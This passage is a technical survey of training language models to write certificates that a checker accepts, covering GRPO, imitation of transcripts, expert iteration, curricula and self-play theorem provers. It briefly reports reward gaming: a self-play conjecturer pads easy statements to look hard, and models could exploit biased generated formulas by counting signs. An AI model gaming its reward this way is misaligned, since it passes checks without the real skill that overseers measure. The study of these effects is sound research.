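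*DRIFT* (2026) uses this arithmetic to define a useful range of difficulty. For at least 80 percent of groups to be mixed, $p$ has to lie between about 0.18 and 0.82. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) logged 800 groups while training a 9-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, with four attempts at each problem. Of these groups, 69 percent gave no update. If every problem were equally hard, $p$ would be about 0.91 or 0.09. A model of that size solves most school problems, so the higher value is more likely, and most of the groups without an update probably had four right answers.

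*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a checkpoint's relative performance and the fraction of problems whose groups are idle because every attempt fails. This is weak evidence that idle groups cause poor performance, since a weaker checkpoint would fail more problems anyway.

GRPO gives extra weight to a rare success. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives the advantage of a passing attempt as $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, where $n^-$ and $n^+$ count the failures and successes in the group. A lone success among eight attempts gets 2.65, and each failure gets −0.38. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains why such updates are noisy. With $k$ successes in a group of $G$ attempts, the update points along the difference between the average gradient of the successes and that of the failures, and the first average rests on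 only $k$ samples. GRPO's advantage formula multiplies this difference by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is 0.33 for one success in eight and 0.5 for four. A group with a lone success therefore moves the model about two thirds as far as an evenly split one, in a direction that depends on a single output.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) and the analysis in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) both leave out the division by the standard deviation. A success then gets $1 - k/G$ and a failure gets $-k/G$, and the multiplier becomes $k(G-k)/G^2$, which is 0.11 for one success in eight and 0.25 for four. Training is steadier, but the model learns more slowly from rare successes. If the checker is sound, a lone success with a certificate is at least correct, whereas an answer key would also reward a lucky guess.

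Another repair is to stop subtracting the group average. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* gives each success +1 and each failure −1, so a group in which everything fails now pushes all its outputs down. It proves that the expected update from such groups raises $1-(1-p)^G$, the probability of at least one success. That is the right objective, but its gradient is $G(1-p)^{G-1}\nabla p$, and

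$$\nabla p = p \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(o \mid x) \;\big|\; o \text{ accepted}\big].$$

At $p = 0.001$, $\nabla p$ is a thousandth of the average gradient from an accepted output, and the noise from eight rejected outputs will usually be much larger. Changing the advantages may help on instances that pass occasionally, but for instances that almost never pass, something else has to raise $p$ first.

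A few hundred samples show which case applies. If none of 300 outputs passes, $p$ is below 1 percent with about 95 percent confidence. At that rate, at least nine in ten groups of eight will be idle because none of their outputs pass.

### Imitating accepted transcripts

If some other program can write certificates, the model can copy it. Amit and colleagues call this Transcript Learning. They call the other program the *honest prover* and the record of its exchange with the checker a *transcript*. For a certificate with no questions from the checker, the transcript is just the answer followed by the certificate. Each iteration goes as follows:

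1. Draw an instance $x$ from the distribution $\mu$.
2. Run the honest prover on $x$ and write down its transcript $\pi^*$. For divisors, the honest prover is Euclid's algorithm.
3. For each token of $\pi^*$, compute the probability that the model gives it after the tokens before it, and the gradient of the logarithm of that probability.
4. Add up the gradients, multiply the sum by the product of the probabilities, and move the parameters a small step in that direction.

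The product in step 4 is the probability $p_\theta(\pi^* \mid x)$ that the model writes the whole transcript. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the step follows, on average, the gradient of

$$A(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\big[p_\theta(\pi^*(x) \mid x)\big],$$

which Amit and colleagues call the agreement. The checker accepts every honest transcript, so the acceptance rate is at least $A$. It can be much higher. A model that answers 240 and 46 with $(14, -73)$ passes the checker but does not agree with a prover that writes $(-9, 47)$. If the prover tossed a coin between two certificates, no model could have an agreement above one half, even if it passed every time. The prover should therefore always write the same certificate for the same instance, as Euclid's algorithm does.

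The product also makes updates tiny at the start of training. In Amit and colleagues' encoding, a small divisor and two small coefficients take nine tokens from a vocabulary of about 210. A model that guesses uniformly gives the right nine a probability of about $10^{-21}$, and the update shrinks by the same factor. Ordinary language-model training omits this factor and maximises the average of $\log p_\theta(\pi^* \mid x)$. If that average is $L$, the acceptance rate is at least $e^L$, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. An average of −0.1 therefore guarantees an acceptance rate of at least about 90 percent. The experiments use nanoGPT, an open-source implementation whose standard loss is the logarithmic one, so they probably did not follow step 4 as written.

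A toy model with one parameter shows how much the logarithm matters. Let $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and let training adjust $z$ by following an exact gradient, with no sampling noise. Climbing $p$ itself moves $z$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, while climbing $\log p$ moves it at the rate $1-p$. The time to reach $p = 0.5$, in units of learning rate times steps, is then:

| Starting $p$ | Climbing $p$ | Climbing $\log p$ |
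|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 7.9 |

Reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward does gradient ascent on $p$, the probability of producing an accepted certificate, so its training time grows roughly as $1/p_0$, where $p_0$ is the starting probability. The training time for imitation with the usual cross-entropy loss grows only as $\log(1/p_0)$.

Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning converges, under four assumptions. The agreement must be a concave function of the parameters. Some parameter vector shorter than $B_{\mathrm{norm}}$ must reach an agreement of at least $1 - \varepsilon/2$. The gradient of any token's log-probability must be no longer than $B_{\mathrm{lip}}$, and the prover must send at most $C$ tokens in all. Then, after

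$$N \ge \frac{4\,C^2\,B_{\mathrm{norm}}^2\,B_{\mathrm{lip}}^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

iterations with a suitable learning rate, the average of the parameter vectors visited has an expected acceptance rate of at least $1-\varepsilon$. Half of $\varepsilon$ covers the best model's own shortfall, and the other half covers the error of stochastic gradient ascent, a standard method whose known bound does the rest of the proof. Doubling the length of the certificate quadruples the number of iterations, and so does halving $\varepsilon$. Short certificates are therefore worth some design effort, at least according to the bound.

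Neural networks do not satisfy the concavity assumption. A function that is concave over all parameter values and never falls below zero must be constant, so the assumption could hold at best within a bounded region. Even in the toy model, $p$ is concave in $z$ only where $p$ is above one half, which excludes the low starting probabilities that make imitation necessary. The theorem is a reason to think the method is sound in principle, but it gives no usable estimate of how many transcripts a transformer needs.

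Training a model can make sense even when a program can already do the job, because the model may take less compute to run. Zhao and Kang (2026) give this reason in *Lecture 13*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Orr Paradise, who co-wrote the self-proving paper. The honest prover has to handle every instance, including the worst, while the model only has to handle those that $\mu$ tends to produce. They add that practitioners rarely use an honest prover for long, because it takes a lot of compute, and usually do a little Transcript Learning before switching to reinforcement learning.

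*S-GRPO* (2026) also combines the two methods. It describes vision-language models that never pass a strict checker in specialised domains, which stalls GRPO, and it adds supervised examples to the reinforcement-learning loop. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the start of a reference solution and has it write the rest. The gradient excludes the given tokens, but the checker judges the whole text. For 240 and 46, a prefix containing the answer 2 and $u = -9$ would leave the model only $v$ to find. Ordinary GRPO solved about 35 percent of the paper's hard problems within 16 attempts, and prefixes made many of the others learnable. The right prefix length at each stage depends on difficulty.

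### Showing the intermediate work

A certificate contains what the checker needs, which may be much less than the model needs to write it. For example, the pair $(-9, 47)$ doesn't show how its numbers were computed. Amit and colleagues therefore train on *annotated* transcripts, in which intermediate steps come before the certificate. An annotator program adds these steps to the training text, and an extractor program deletes them from the model's output before the checker runs, so they cannot affect soundness.

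For divisors the steps come from the extended version of Euclid's algorithm. For 240 and 46, the annotator records three numbers at each step:

| Step | $s$ | $r$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 240 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 46 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | −4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Here $q$ is the whole number of times that the next $r$ goes into the current one. To get each new $r$, the algorithm takes the $r$ from two rows up and subtracts $q$ times the $r$ from one row up. It computes $s$ the same way. Row 3 has $r = 240 - 5 \cdot 46 = 10$ and $s = 1 - 5 \cdot 0 = 1$. The row after the last would have $r = 6 - 1 \cdot 4 = 2$, which is the greatest common divisor, and $s = -4 - 1 \cdot 5 = -9$, which is $u$. Then $v = (2 + 9 \cdot 240)/46 = 47$. Each step is a small multiplication and a subtraction, whereas without the table the network has to produce −9 from 240 and 46 in a single step.

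To keep the sequences short, the annotator stops after $T$ steps. Euclid's algorithm needs at most 18 divisions for numbers up to 10,000 when the larger comes first, with 6,765 and 4,181 as the worst pair, and most pairs need far fewer. Because the encoding puts the divisor before the steps, the steps can help the model write the certificate but not find the divisor.

The method requires a procedure whose steps are few enough to write down. A program that searches for a satisfying assignment can record its search, but on hard formulas the record may be enormous, and most of it covers dead ends. For a Lean proof, the nearest equivalent to such a record is an informal argument placed before the formal one, and a person or a program has to write that argument.

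### Building the instance from the certificate

For many problems nobody has an efficient honest prover, but a program can still produce solved examples by starting from the solution. Euclid's algorithm can run in reverse. Choose the answer 2 and the quotients 2, 1, 1, 4 and 5, then build upwards:

$$2 \cdot 2 + 0 = 4,\quad 1 \cdot 4 + 2 = 6,\quad 1 \cdot 6 + 4 = 10,\quad 4 \cdot 10 + 6 = 46,\quad 5 \cdot 46 + 10 = 240.$$

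The result is the pair 240 and 46, with its whole table of steps. For divisors this gains nothing, since the forward algorithm is fast, but the same idea works for satisfiability, where the forward search can be hopeless:

1. Choose a random true-or-false value for each of 100 variables, and keep this assignment as the certificate.
2. Draw a random clause, which is a condition on three variables of the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".
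3. Discard the clause if the assignment violates it, which happens one time in eight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the formula has, say, 400 clauses.

Every formula made this way comes with a certificate that the checker accepts, at almost no cost.

These formulas may differ from the ones the model will be given later, because discarding the violated clauses biases the signs toward the hidden assignment. Seven of a clause's eight possible sign patterns survive, and in those seven the individual conditions agree with the hidden assignment 4 times in 7 on average, compared with 1 in 2 for an unbiased draw. A variable in a 400-clause formula appears about 12 times. For a variable that appears exactly 12 times, choosing the more frequent sign, and tossing a coin for ties, recovers the hidden value with a probability of about 69 percent. A model can learn to count signs this way and pass more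 often without getting better at formulas from any other source.

The method also favours easy formulas. A formula with a thousand satisfying assignments is a thousand times as likely to be generated as one of the same length with a single satisfying assignment, because any of the thousand could have been the hidden one. The problem is milder for divisors. If the program draws quotients evenly from 1 to 10, the quotient 1 turns up 10 percent of the time, compared with about 41.5 percent for random pairs of large numbers.

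None of this produces a false accept, since the certificates are genuine. But the acceptance rate depends on the distribution of instances, so the rate on backward-built instances may be a poor estimate of the rate on $\mu$. It is sensible to use backward-built instances only for imitation, until the model sometimes passes on instances from $\mu$. Reinforcement learning needs no certificates in advance, so training can then switch to it on $\mu$. The test set should come from $\mu$ throughout.

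### Retraining on accepted outputs

A model that passes occasionally can supply its own transcripts. The usual name for the procedure is *expert iteration*, and Zhao and Kang describe its loop, though not under that name:

1. Sample many attempts at many instances from the current model.
2. Run the checker and keep only the accepted outputs.
3. Train the model to imitate them, as in Transcript Learning.
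4. Go back to step 1 with the new model.

At $p = 0.001$, a million attempts yield about a thousand accepted outputs, whether the method is expert iteration or GRPO with groups of eight. GRPO uses each success for one round of updates and then discards it. Expert iteration can train on it repeatedly and keep it for later rounds, so it gets more training from each success, which matters most when successes are rare. Checking a million divisor certificates takes almost no time, but at the 0.41 seconds per proof that Milikic and colleagues measured for Lean during training, checking a million proofs would take nearly five days.

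A model that learned the accepted outputs perfectly would produce only the old model's accepted outputs on each training instance. The gain on new instances depends on how well this generalises. The accepted set also contains more outputs from easy instances. With eight attempts each, an instance that passes half the time contributes four outputs on average and one that passes 1 percent of the time contributes 0.08, a ratio of 50 to 1. Keeping at most one accepted output per instance cuts the ratio to about 13 to 1.

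Like reinforcement learning, the loop learns nothing if the checker accepts nothing. Checking smaller pieces can help. If a certificate has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, the whole certificate passes about once in a thousand tries. If a checker can confirm each step separately and the model retries each one until it passes, the model completes the certificate after generating about 20 steps on average. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for this kind of filtering with learned step checkers. The paper applies the filtering when the model is in use, but the outputs could also serve as training data.

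### Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback

Amit and colleagues' second algorithm does without the honest prover and learns from the model's own outputs:

1. Draw an instance $x$ from $\mu$.
2. Let the model write an answer.
3. In each round, compute the checker's question and let the model reply. For a plain certificate there is one round, with no real question.
4. While the model writes, record the gradient of the log-probability of each of its tokens.
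5. Run the checker. If it accepts, add the sum of the recorded gradients, times the learning rate, to the parameters. If it rejects, leave them alone.
6. Repeat for a fixed number of iterations.

Transcript Learning multiplies its update by the probability of the transcript. Step 5 omits this factor because sampling already weights each output by its probability. For example, an output with probability 0.01 appears in about one attempt in a hundred. By the policy-gradient identity, the update is therefore, on average, the gradient of the acceptance rate.

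Expert iteration is closely related to this algorithm. One gradient step with the logarithmic loss on a fresh batch of accepted outputs has the same direction as this algorithm's update, but expert iteration takes many steps on the same batch before it samples again.

Unlike GRPO, the algorithm has no baseline, so it still changes the model when everything in a batch passes. For an instance that always passes, these changes average to zero and only add noise. When everything in a batch fails, neither method changes the model.

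This is why the starting model has to succeed sometimes. A language model gives every output some positive probability, but a probability of $10^{-21}$ is effectively zero for any realistic sampling budget. Amit and colleagues propose training a starting model with Transcript Learning until its acceptance rate is some $\delta$ above zero, and then raising that rate with reinforcement learning. They leave the convergence of the reinforcement learning stage to future work. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (2025) has since proved convergence guarantees for training on yes-or-no rewards, with a sharp threshold for the step size.

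### The divisor experiment

Amit and colleagues compared their training methods on greatest common divisors, using 6.3-million-parameter transformers with 8 layers, 8 attention heads and 256 embedding dimensions. They trained each model from scratch on a single GPU. They drew integers between 1 and 10,000 from a log-uniform distribution, so about half were 100 or less, and the model wrote numbers in base 210. The distribution and the base follow earlier work by François Charton, who had found that both speed up learning of greatest common divisors.

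The paper gives the size of the training set as about 10 million sequences in one place and 1.024 million in another. The imitation runs took 100,000 iterations with batches of 1,024, about 100 million samples with repeats. On the 1,000 test pairs, the results in percentages were:

| Training | Right divisor | Accepted | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 99.8 | no certificate | 100,000 |
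| Transcript Learning | 98.8 | 60.3 | 100,000 |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6 | 96.0 | 100,000 |
| Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback | at least the accepted share | 78.3 or 79.3 | 4,000,000 |

Amit and colleagues tested the reinforcement-learning method in only one run. The final acceptance rate is 79.3 percent in the paper's text and 78.3 percent in its results table. The starting rate is less certain, at 40 percent in the text and about 48 percent in the plot of the run. The checker never accepts a wrong answer, so the share of correct answers was at least as high as the acceptance rate.

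The reinforcement learning run took a month and four days, while an imitation run with annotations took about 75 minutes. Each reinforcement learning iteration lasted about 0.7 seconds, some 16 times as long as an imitation step, probably because the model writes its outputs token by token, whereas imitation processes a whole sequence in one pass. Reinforcement learning beat plain imitation by 18 or 19 points and needed no further transcripts after the start, but adding annotations to imitation improved results far more in a small fraction of the time.

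Acceptance also rose with the number of steps shown in the annotations. Amit and colleagues varied the cutoff $T$ in 18 runs, with three random seeds for each value. A model that merely carried out Euclid's algorithm in the text could certify only pairs for which the algorithm finishes within $T$ steps. Amit and colleagues estimated the share of these pairs from 100,000 samples, and every model's acceptance rate exceeded it. They conclude that the models generalise beyond the annotations. This seems right, but plain Transcript Learning had already shown it, because its model certified 60.3 percent of pairs with no steps in view, when the limit for $T = 0$ is zero.

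The choice of number base mattered less. Amit and colleagues trained models on 68 bases between 2 and 1,386, with 17 bases for each number of distinct prime factors from one to four. Bases with more prime factors gave higher acceptance rates, but only by a few percentage points. The runs were short, with 20,000 iterations on about a million sequences.

The experiment shows that reinforcement from a bare accept or reject can raise acceptance without any examples to copy, but it is weak evidence about getting started. At an acceptance rate of 40 percent, 98 percent of groups of eight would contain both accepted and rejected attempts, so the reinforcement-learning run began where the reward almost always gives a signal. The experiment does not show how the method would perform at an acceptance rate of 1 percent.

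The divisor problem is also unusually favorable, because Euclid's algorithm supplies unlimited free transcripts and its working fits in a short table. Hard satisfiability formulas and Lean theorems have no known equivalent, and a trained model would be most useful for those. The ranking of the methods might well change where transcripts are scarce, because the cost of reinforcement learning would then have to be weighed against the cost of writing proofs by hand.

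Large language models have already read a great deal of mathematics and code, so they may occasionally pass a checker without special training. The first stage could then be short or unnecessary. It is less clear how often they can do this with demanding checkers. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) calls training on checkable outcomes the dominant recipe for the last stage of building a language model, but describes reinforcement learning on program verifiers as newer and less developed.

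## Ordering training by difficulty

A certificate with many steps fails if any one of them is wrong. Suppose the model gets each step right with probability $q$, independently of the others. A certificate with $n$ steps then passes with probability $q^n$, which gives these percentages:

| Steps | $q = 0.9$ | $q = 0.99$ | $q = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9 | 90.4 | 99.0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 60.5 | 95.1 |
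| 200 | under 0.0001 | 13.4 | 81.9 |

A model that writes each step correctly with probability $q = 0.9$ needs about 194 attempts on average to produce one acceptable 50-step certificate. With $q = 0.99$, it needs fewer than two. For groups of eight, the useful range of acceptance rates is about 0.18 to 0.82. Certificates of 2 to 16 steps fall in this range when $q = 0.9$, and certificates of 20 to 170 steps do when $q = 0.99$. Training should therefore start with short certificates and move to longer ones as $q$ rises.

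The same formula can help decide how good the model should be before the certificates get longer. A model that passes a fraction $a$ of 10-step instances should pass about $a^5$ of 50-step ones, which is 3 percent for $a = 0.5$, 24 percent for $a = 0.75$ and 59 percent for $a = 0.9$. Going from 75 to 90 percent on the short instances would therefore more than double the success rate on the long ones.

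In practice, steps are not independent, and some are harder than others. Long certificates can pass more often than the formula predicts, because a model that reasons before answering may notice a wrong step and redo it. They can also pass less often, because later steps may involve larger numbers or depend on more of the earlier text. If long instances need a step that never occurs in short ones, training on short ones will not teach it.

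### Measuring difficulty

Instance size is the easiest measure of difficulty, but it can be misleading. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of 10,000 and 5,000 in one division but needs 18 for the smaller pair 6,765 and 4,181. The number of divisions is a better measure for this task, and a program can also compute it before training starts.

Certificate length is a flawed measure of difficulty for different reasons. For a satisfiability problem, it equals the number of variables, however easy or hard the search is. For a Lean theorem, the length is unknown until someone finds a proof, and even then a shorter one may exist.

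*SATURN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates the difficulty of a satisfiability problem from the number of conditions per clause $n$, the number of variables $k$ and the number of clauses $l$.

$$D(n,k,l) = \log_2 k + 2\log_2 l - n + \frac{k}{n}$$

A formula with five variables and five three-condition clauses scores 5.6, and one with fifteen such clauses scores 8.8. The score explained 71 and 72 percent of the variance in two models' success rates, which is enough to sort problems into stages. For conventional solvers, theory predicts that random three-condition formulas are hardest near 4.26 clauses per variable. Liu and colleagues argue that this peak barely appears in language models, which work by trial and checking.

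The current acceptance rate most directly measures what training needs, but estimating it takes repeated attempts, and it changes as the model learns. It also doesn't distinguish hard instances from impossible ones. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) trained a prover on LeanWorkbook, about 89,000 Lean statements translated automatically from ordinary mathematical language. A manual examination of 20 statements that the system had failed to prove found that only 7 were provable. A curriculum that keeps returning to whatever never passes would therefore use much of its compute on false statements. Having the prover also attempt each statement's negation would identify some of them.

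### Stages and moving ranges

The simplest curriculum fixes its stages in advance, for example 2,000 updates on formulas with ten variables and then 2,000 on formulas with twenty. It needs no measurement during training, but the programmer has to guess how fast the model will learn. Some groups will contain only failures if the switch comes too early, or only passes if it comes too late.

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the difficulty of problems according to the model's own results. It has 400 tasks, called environments, each with a text template, a program that generates problems at difficulty level 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a program that scores the output. Some of the scoring programs are certificate checkers, such as the one for Sudoku, which tests a filled grid against the rules. Others, such as the one for sorting a list, compare the output with the result of a program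 that solves the problem. In each environment, a model that can solve problems at one level can also solve those at lower levels. For example, a model that can sort 11 numbers can sort 10, because it could add a smallest number to the list, sort all 11 and remove the one it added.

Each environment keeps its own range of levels, which moves as follows:

1. The range starts with level 0 alone.
2. For each new problem, the program draws a level evenly from the range.
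3. It counts the attempts at the top level and how many of them are correct.
4. Once it has counted enough attempts, it adds the next level if at least 90 percent were correct. It then resets the counts, whatever the result.
5. If the range has grown past a fixed width, it drops the lowest level.

Zeng and colleagues track the *effective prompt ratio*, the percentage of prompts whose attempts receive different rewards. Like Ji and colleagues and Tan, they train only on those prompts, and they keep drawing prompts until the batch is full. At a ratio of 20 percent, the model writes five groups of attempts for each one used in training, and writing attempts is usually the slowest part of a run.

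One experiment compared the moving difficulty range with fixed ranges of 0 to 1, 0 to 20 and 0 to 100, training a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting and on multiplication. With a low ceiling, the ratio eventually fell to zero because the model had mastered everything in the range, and learning stopped. With a high ceiling, the ratio stayed above zero but well below the ratio for the moving range, because most problems were too hard. The moving range did about as well as the fixed range of 0 to 20 or better, even though the test problems came from levels 0 to 19, which favoured that fixed range.

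Zeng and colleagues also trained four models on 256 environments at once. After 400 steps, the top levels of the moving ranges varied from 0 to 12 across environments. Using a fixed range of 0 to 20 for every environment gave worse results, but this is a weak baseline. Eight of its 21 levels were harder than any the moving ranges had reached, so over a third of its problems were probably too hard for the models to learn much from. A separate fixed range for each environment would be a fairer test, though it would require choosing 256 ranges by hand, which the method avoids.

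Some environments were still at level 0 after 400 steps. The rule can't help there because there is no easier level, so whoever writes the generator has to make level 0 easy enough for the starting model to pass sometimes. For divisors, level 0 could be pairs in which one number divides the other.

A lucky count can also raise the range too soon, and the rule never lowers the top level afterward. A model with a true success rate of 85 percent will get at least 90 out of 100 right about one time in ten, and the rule then raises the range. Over twenty such counts, the chance of this happening at least once is about 88 percent. Letting the range move down after a poor count would be a simple way to correct this.

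For the main experiment, Zeng and colleagues continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning on a fixed dataset. Training on all 400 environments raised its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 GPU hours. Continuing on the old dataset raised it by 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU hours. The two runs used different problems as well as different schedules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule.

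### A curriculum of satisfiability problems

Liu and colleagues' curriculum is closer to a pure certificate task, because the model has to write a satisfying assignment. The generator produces only satisfiable formulas. Before each stage, the model tries each formula in a fresh set once. If its success rate exceeds a threshold, the curriculum moves to harder formulas. Otherwise the model trains with GRPO at the current difficulty and is retested after every 250 training samples until it passes.

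The threshold was 50 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 75 percent for one with 7 billion. The smaller model started on formulas with five variables and five clauses, and the larger one on formulas with five variables and thirteen clauses. Before any training, their single-attempt success rates on these formulas were 36.7 and 53.9 percent, so neither needed a stage of imitation first.

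The table gives single-attempt success rates in percent. The last column is the approximate rate for a program that picks the five values at random, since a random assignment satisfies a three-condition clause seven times in eight.

| Model | Clauses | Before | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5 | 36.7 | 59.7 | 70.3 | 51 |
| 1.5 billion | 8 | 20.3 | 41.0 | 47.0 | 34 |
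| 7 billion | 13 | 53.9 | 73.0 | 89.5 | 18 |
| 7 billion | 15 | 39.3 | 65.7 | 85.4 | 13 |

The smaller model began below chance. Some of its outputs probably contained no readable assignment, so part of its improvement probably came from learning to finish in the required format. The larger model started far above chance and improved by a wide margin, so it must have become better at finding satisfying assignments. But five variables allow only 32 assignments, and a model could try them all, so harder problems are a better test. On 1,000 formulas from ten harder levels not used in training, the average share solved within three attempts rose from 10.1 to 24.2 percent for the smaller model and from 36.1 to 64.2 percent for the larger.

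### Easier variants of a hard instance

When the goal is to solve a single hard instance, the curriculum can consist of variations on it. Deleting clauses from a formula makes it easier, because every assignment that satisfies the full formula also satisfies the shorter one. Deleting more and more clauses gives a sequence of instances from the original down to a trivial one. For a theorem about all whole numbers, a variant might cover only even numbers or assume an extra condition.

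AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, combines a broad curriculum with variants of this kind. According to Nature Asia (2025), in a press summary of the *Nature* paper, the system converted 80 million mathematical statements into formal ones and then learned to find proofs of them by reinforcement learning. *DeepMind's latest*, a press article, reports that after a few weeks of training AlphaProof scored well on most benchmarks built from past school competitions but struggled with the hardest problems. For those, the team added Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, in which the same networks and tree search keep learning, but from variants of the one problem at hand instead of the broad database.

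Training on easier variants of a problem is useful when the checker accepts almost none of the model's proofs of the original. Accepted proofs of the variants give training something to reinforce, and the steps they share with a proof of the original become more probable. The checker must still accept a proof of the original statement. Each hard problem needs its own training run, so the method is worthwhile only when a few instances matter a great deal.

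Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, reaching the silver-medal standard. Because that result is for the whole system, it doesn't show how much the variants or the order of training contributed.

### Splitting a proof into lemmas

Checking a certificate in pieces saves attempts even when each piece is several steps long. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.9, it has to generate about 143 steps on average to complete a 50-step proof split into five ten-step lemmas, compared with about 9,700 if it writes the proof whole.

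Euclid's algorithm splits divisor certificates in this way. Each division replaces a pair $(a, b)$ with a smaller pair $(b, r)$ that has the same greatest common divisor, where $r = a - cb$. If $(s, t)$ certifies $(b, r)$, then $(t, s - ct)$ certifies $(a, b)$.

| Pair | Quotient $c$ | Certificate | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6 | 1 | −1, 2 | −10 + 12 = 2 |
| 46, 10 | 4 | 2, −9 | 92 − 90 = 2 |
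| 240, 46 | 5 | −9, 47 | −2160 + 2162 = 2 |

Each row needs one multiplication and one subtraction, given the row above. A model could practise on single rows and then on longer chains.

For theorems, someone has to invent the lemmas. One LeanWorkbook statement is that 24 divides $p^2 - q^2$ for all primes $p \ge q \ge 5$. It follows from two easier facts. The square of an odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8, and the square of a number not divisible by 3 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. So 8 and 3 both divide the difference, and therefore 24 does too.

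A proposed lemma may be false, as hard to prove as the theorem, or no help in proving it. Lean can detect the last problem with little compute. The model first writes a proof of the theorem with `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof, and Lean checks whether the theorem follows from the lemmas. The lemmas are worth trying to prove only if it does. Finally, Lean checks the complete file, without any `sorry`, so splitting the work does not weaken soundness. Bodla and Yang's search uses proposed subgoals with a frozen prover, so its results are evidence about finding proofs this way but not about training on the subgoals.

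### Models that propose their own problems

The problems can also come from a model. Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover is a single language model that alternates between two jobs, writing conjectures and proving them. Each iteration goes roughly like this:

1. Give the model a theorem, its verified proof and a lemma from that proof, and have it write a related conjecture.
2. Have it write 32 proofs for each conjecture, and 32 for each dataset statement that still lacks a proof.
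3. Run the checker on all of them.
4. For training the conjecturer, keep the conjectures that passed at least once but no more than a quarter of the time, and whose accepted proof uses the given lemma.
5. For training the prover, keep the accepted proofs of statements and conjectures that passed less than half the time.
6. Train the model to imitate what it kept.

In one example, the model started from the fact that $1 + x^2 \le (1+x)^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and conjectured that $(1+x)^{2n} \ge 1 + x^n$ for every whole number $n \ge 1$. The new statement is harder, but much the same technique proves it.

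The pass rates in step 4 are far below the 90 percent at which Zeng and colleagues raise the difficulty. Imitation can use a conjecture with a single accepted proof, whereas GRPO learns most from groups with a fair mixture of accepted and rejected proofs. If 1 percent of attempts at a conjecture succeed, 32 attempts have about a 27 percent chance of producing at least one accepted proof. False conjectures only waste compute, since a sound checker accepts no proof of them.

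At one point in Dong and Ma's run with Isabelle, the model wrote 2.5 million proofs for 79,000 unproved statements in the dataset, and only 131 were correct, too few for training on them to change the model much. Proofs of the conjectures the system generated were correct far more often. In the main run, with Lean, the system wrote 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs over 48 iterations. It proved 28.5 percent of LeanWorkbook, compared with about 13 percent for expert iteration. On miniF2F, a test set of school-level competition problems, the share solved within 128 attempts rose from 50.4 percent for the starting model to 61.2 percent.

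An ablation suggests that the conjectures helped mostly by making it possible to find other proofs. The final model still scored 58.3 percent when retrained only on the run's proofs of dataset statements. Including the proofs of conjectures added about 3 points.

A proposer that earns reward whenever somebody proves its statement will drift towards trivial statements. The limit of one quarter on the pass rate blocks this, but it creates an incentive to make easy mathematics look complicated. Dong and Ma therefore divide the length of the shortest accepted proof by the length of the conjecture and discard the lowest fifth, which removes long statements with short proofs. An example in their appendix shows what such padding looks like. For positive $a$, $b$ and $c$ that sum to 1, the model asked for a proof that

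$$\frac{a}{a^2} + \frac{b}{b^2} + \frac{c}{c^2} \ge \frac34 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{(a+b+c)^2} + \frac{1}{(b+c+a)^2} + \frac{1}{(c+a+b)^2} \ge \frac34.$$

Every denominator in the second part equals 1, so that part reduces to the statement that 3 is at least three quarters. Each term in the first part is greater than 1. Dong and Ma give the example to illustrate the output format and do not report whether the filters kept it.

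The conjectures also became monotonous, and in early experiments most were algebraic manipulations, even when the starting theorem came from number theory. Dong and Ma now limit how often any one lemma may appear in the prompts, and give more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved statements in the dataset. Zeng and colleagues avoid model-written problems because the problems or their verifiers may be wrong, and they found that frontier models struggled to design environments where checking is easier than solving. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) analyses when a prover and a conjecturer can enlarge the set of theorems they can prove. Earlier theory of self-play mostly covers opponents, as in games, while a conjecturer and a prover cooperate.

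### Long move sequences in the Andrews–Curtis problem

Certificates can be extremely long for the Andrews–Curtis conjecture, an open question in group theory since 1965. A presentation describes a group by listing some symbols, called generators, and some products of them, called relators, that equal the identity. Even a complicated presentation may describe the trivial group, which has a single element. The conjecture is that if such a presentation has as many relators as generators, it can always be reduced to the obvious presentation using a few kinds of simple moves, such as multiplying one relator by another. The certificate for a presentation is the list of moves that reduces it. The checker replays the moves and confirms that the result is the obvious presentation.

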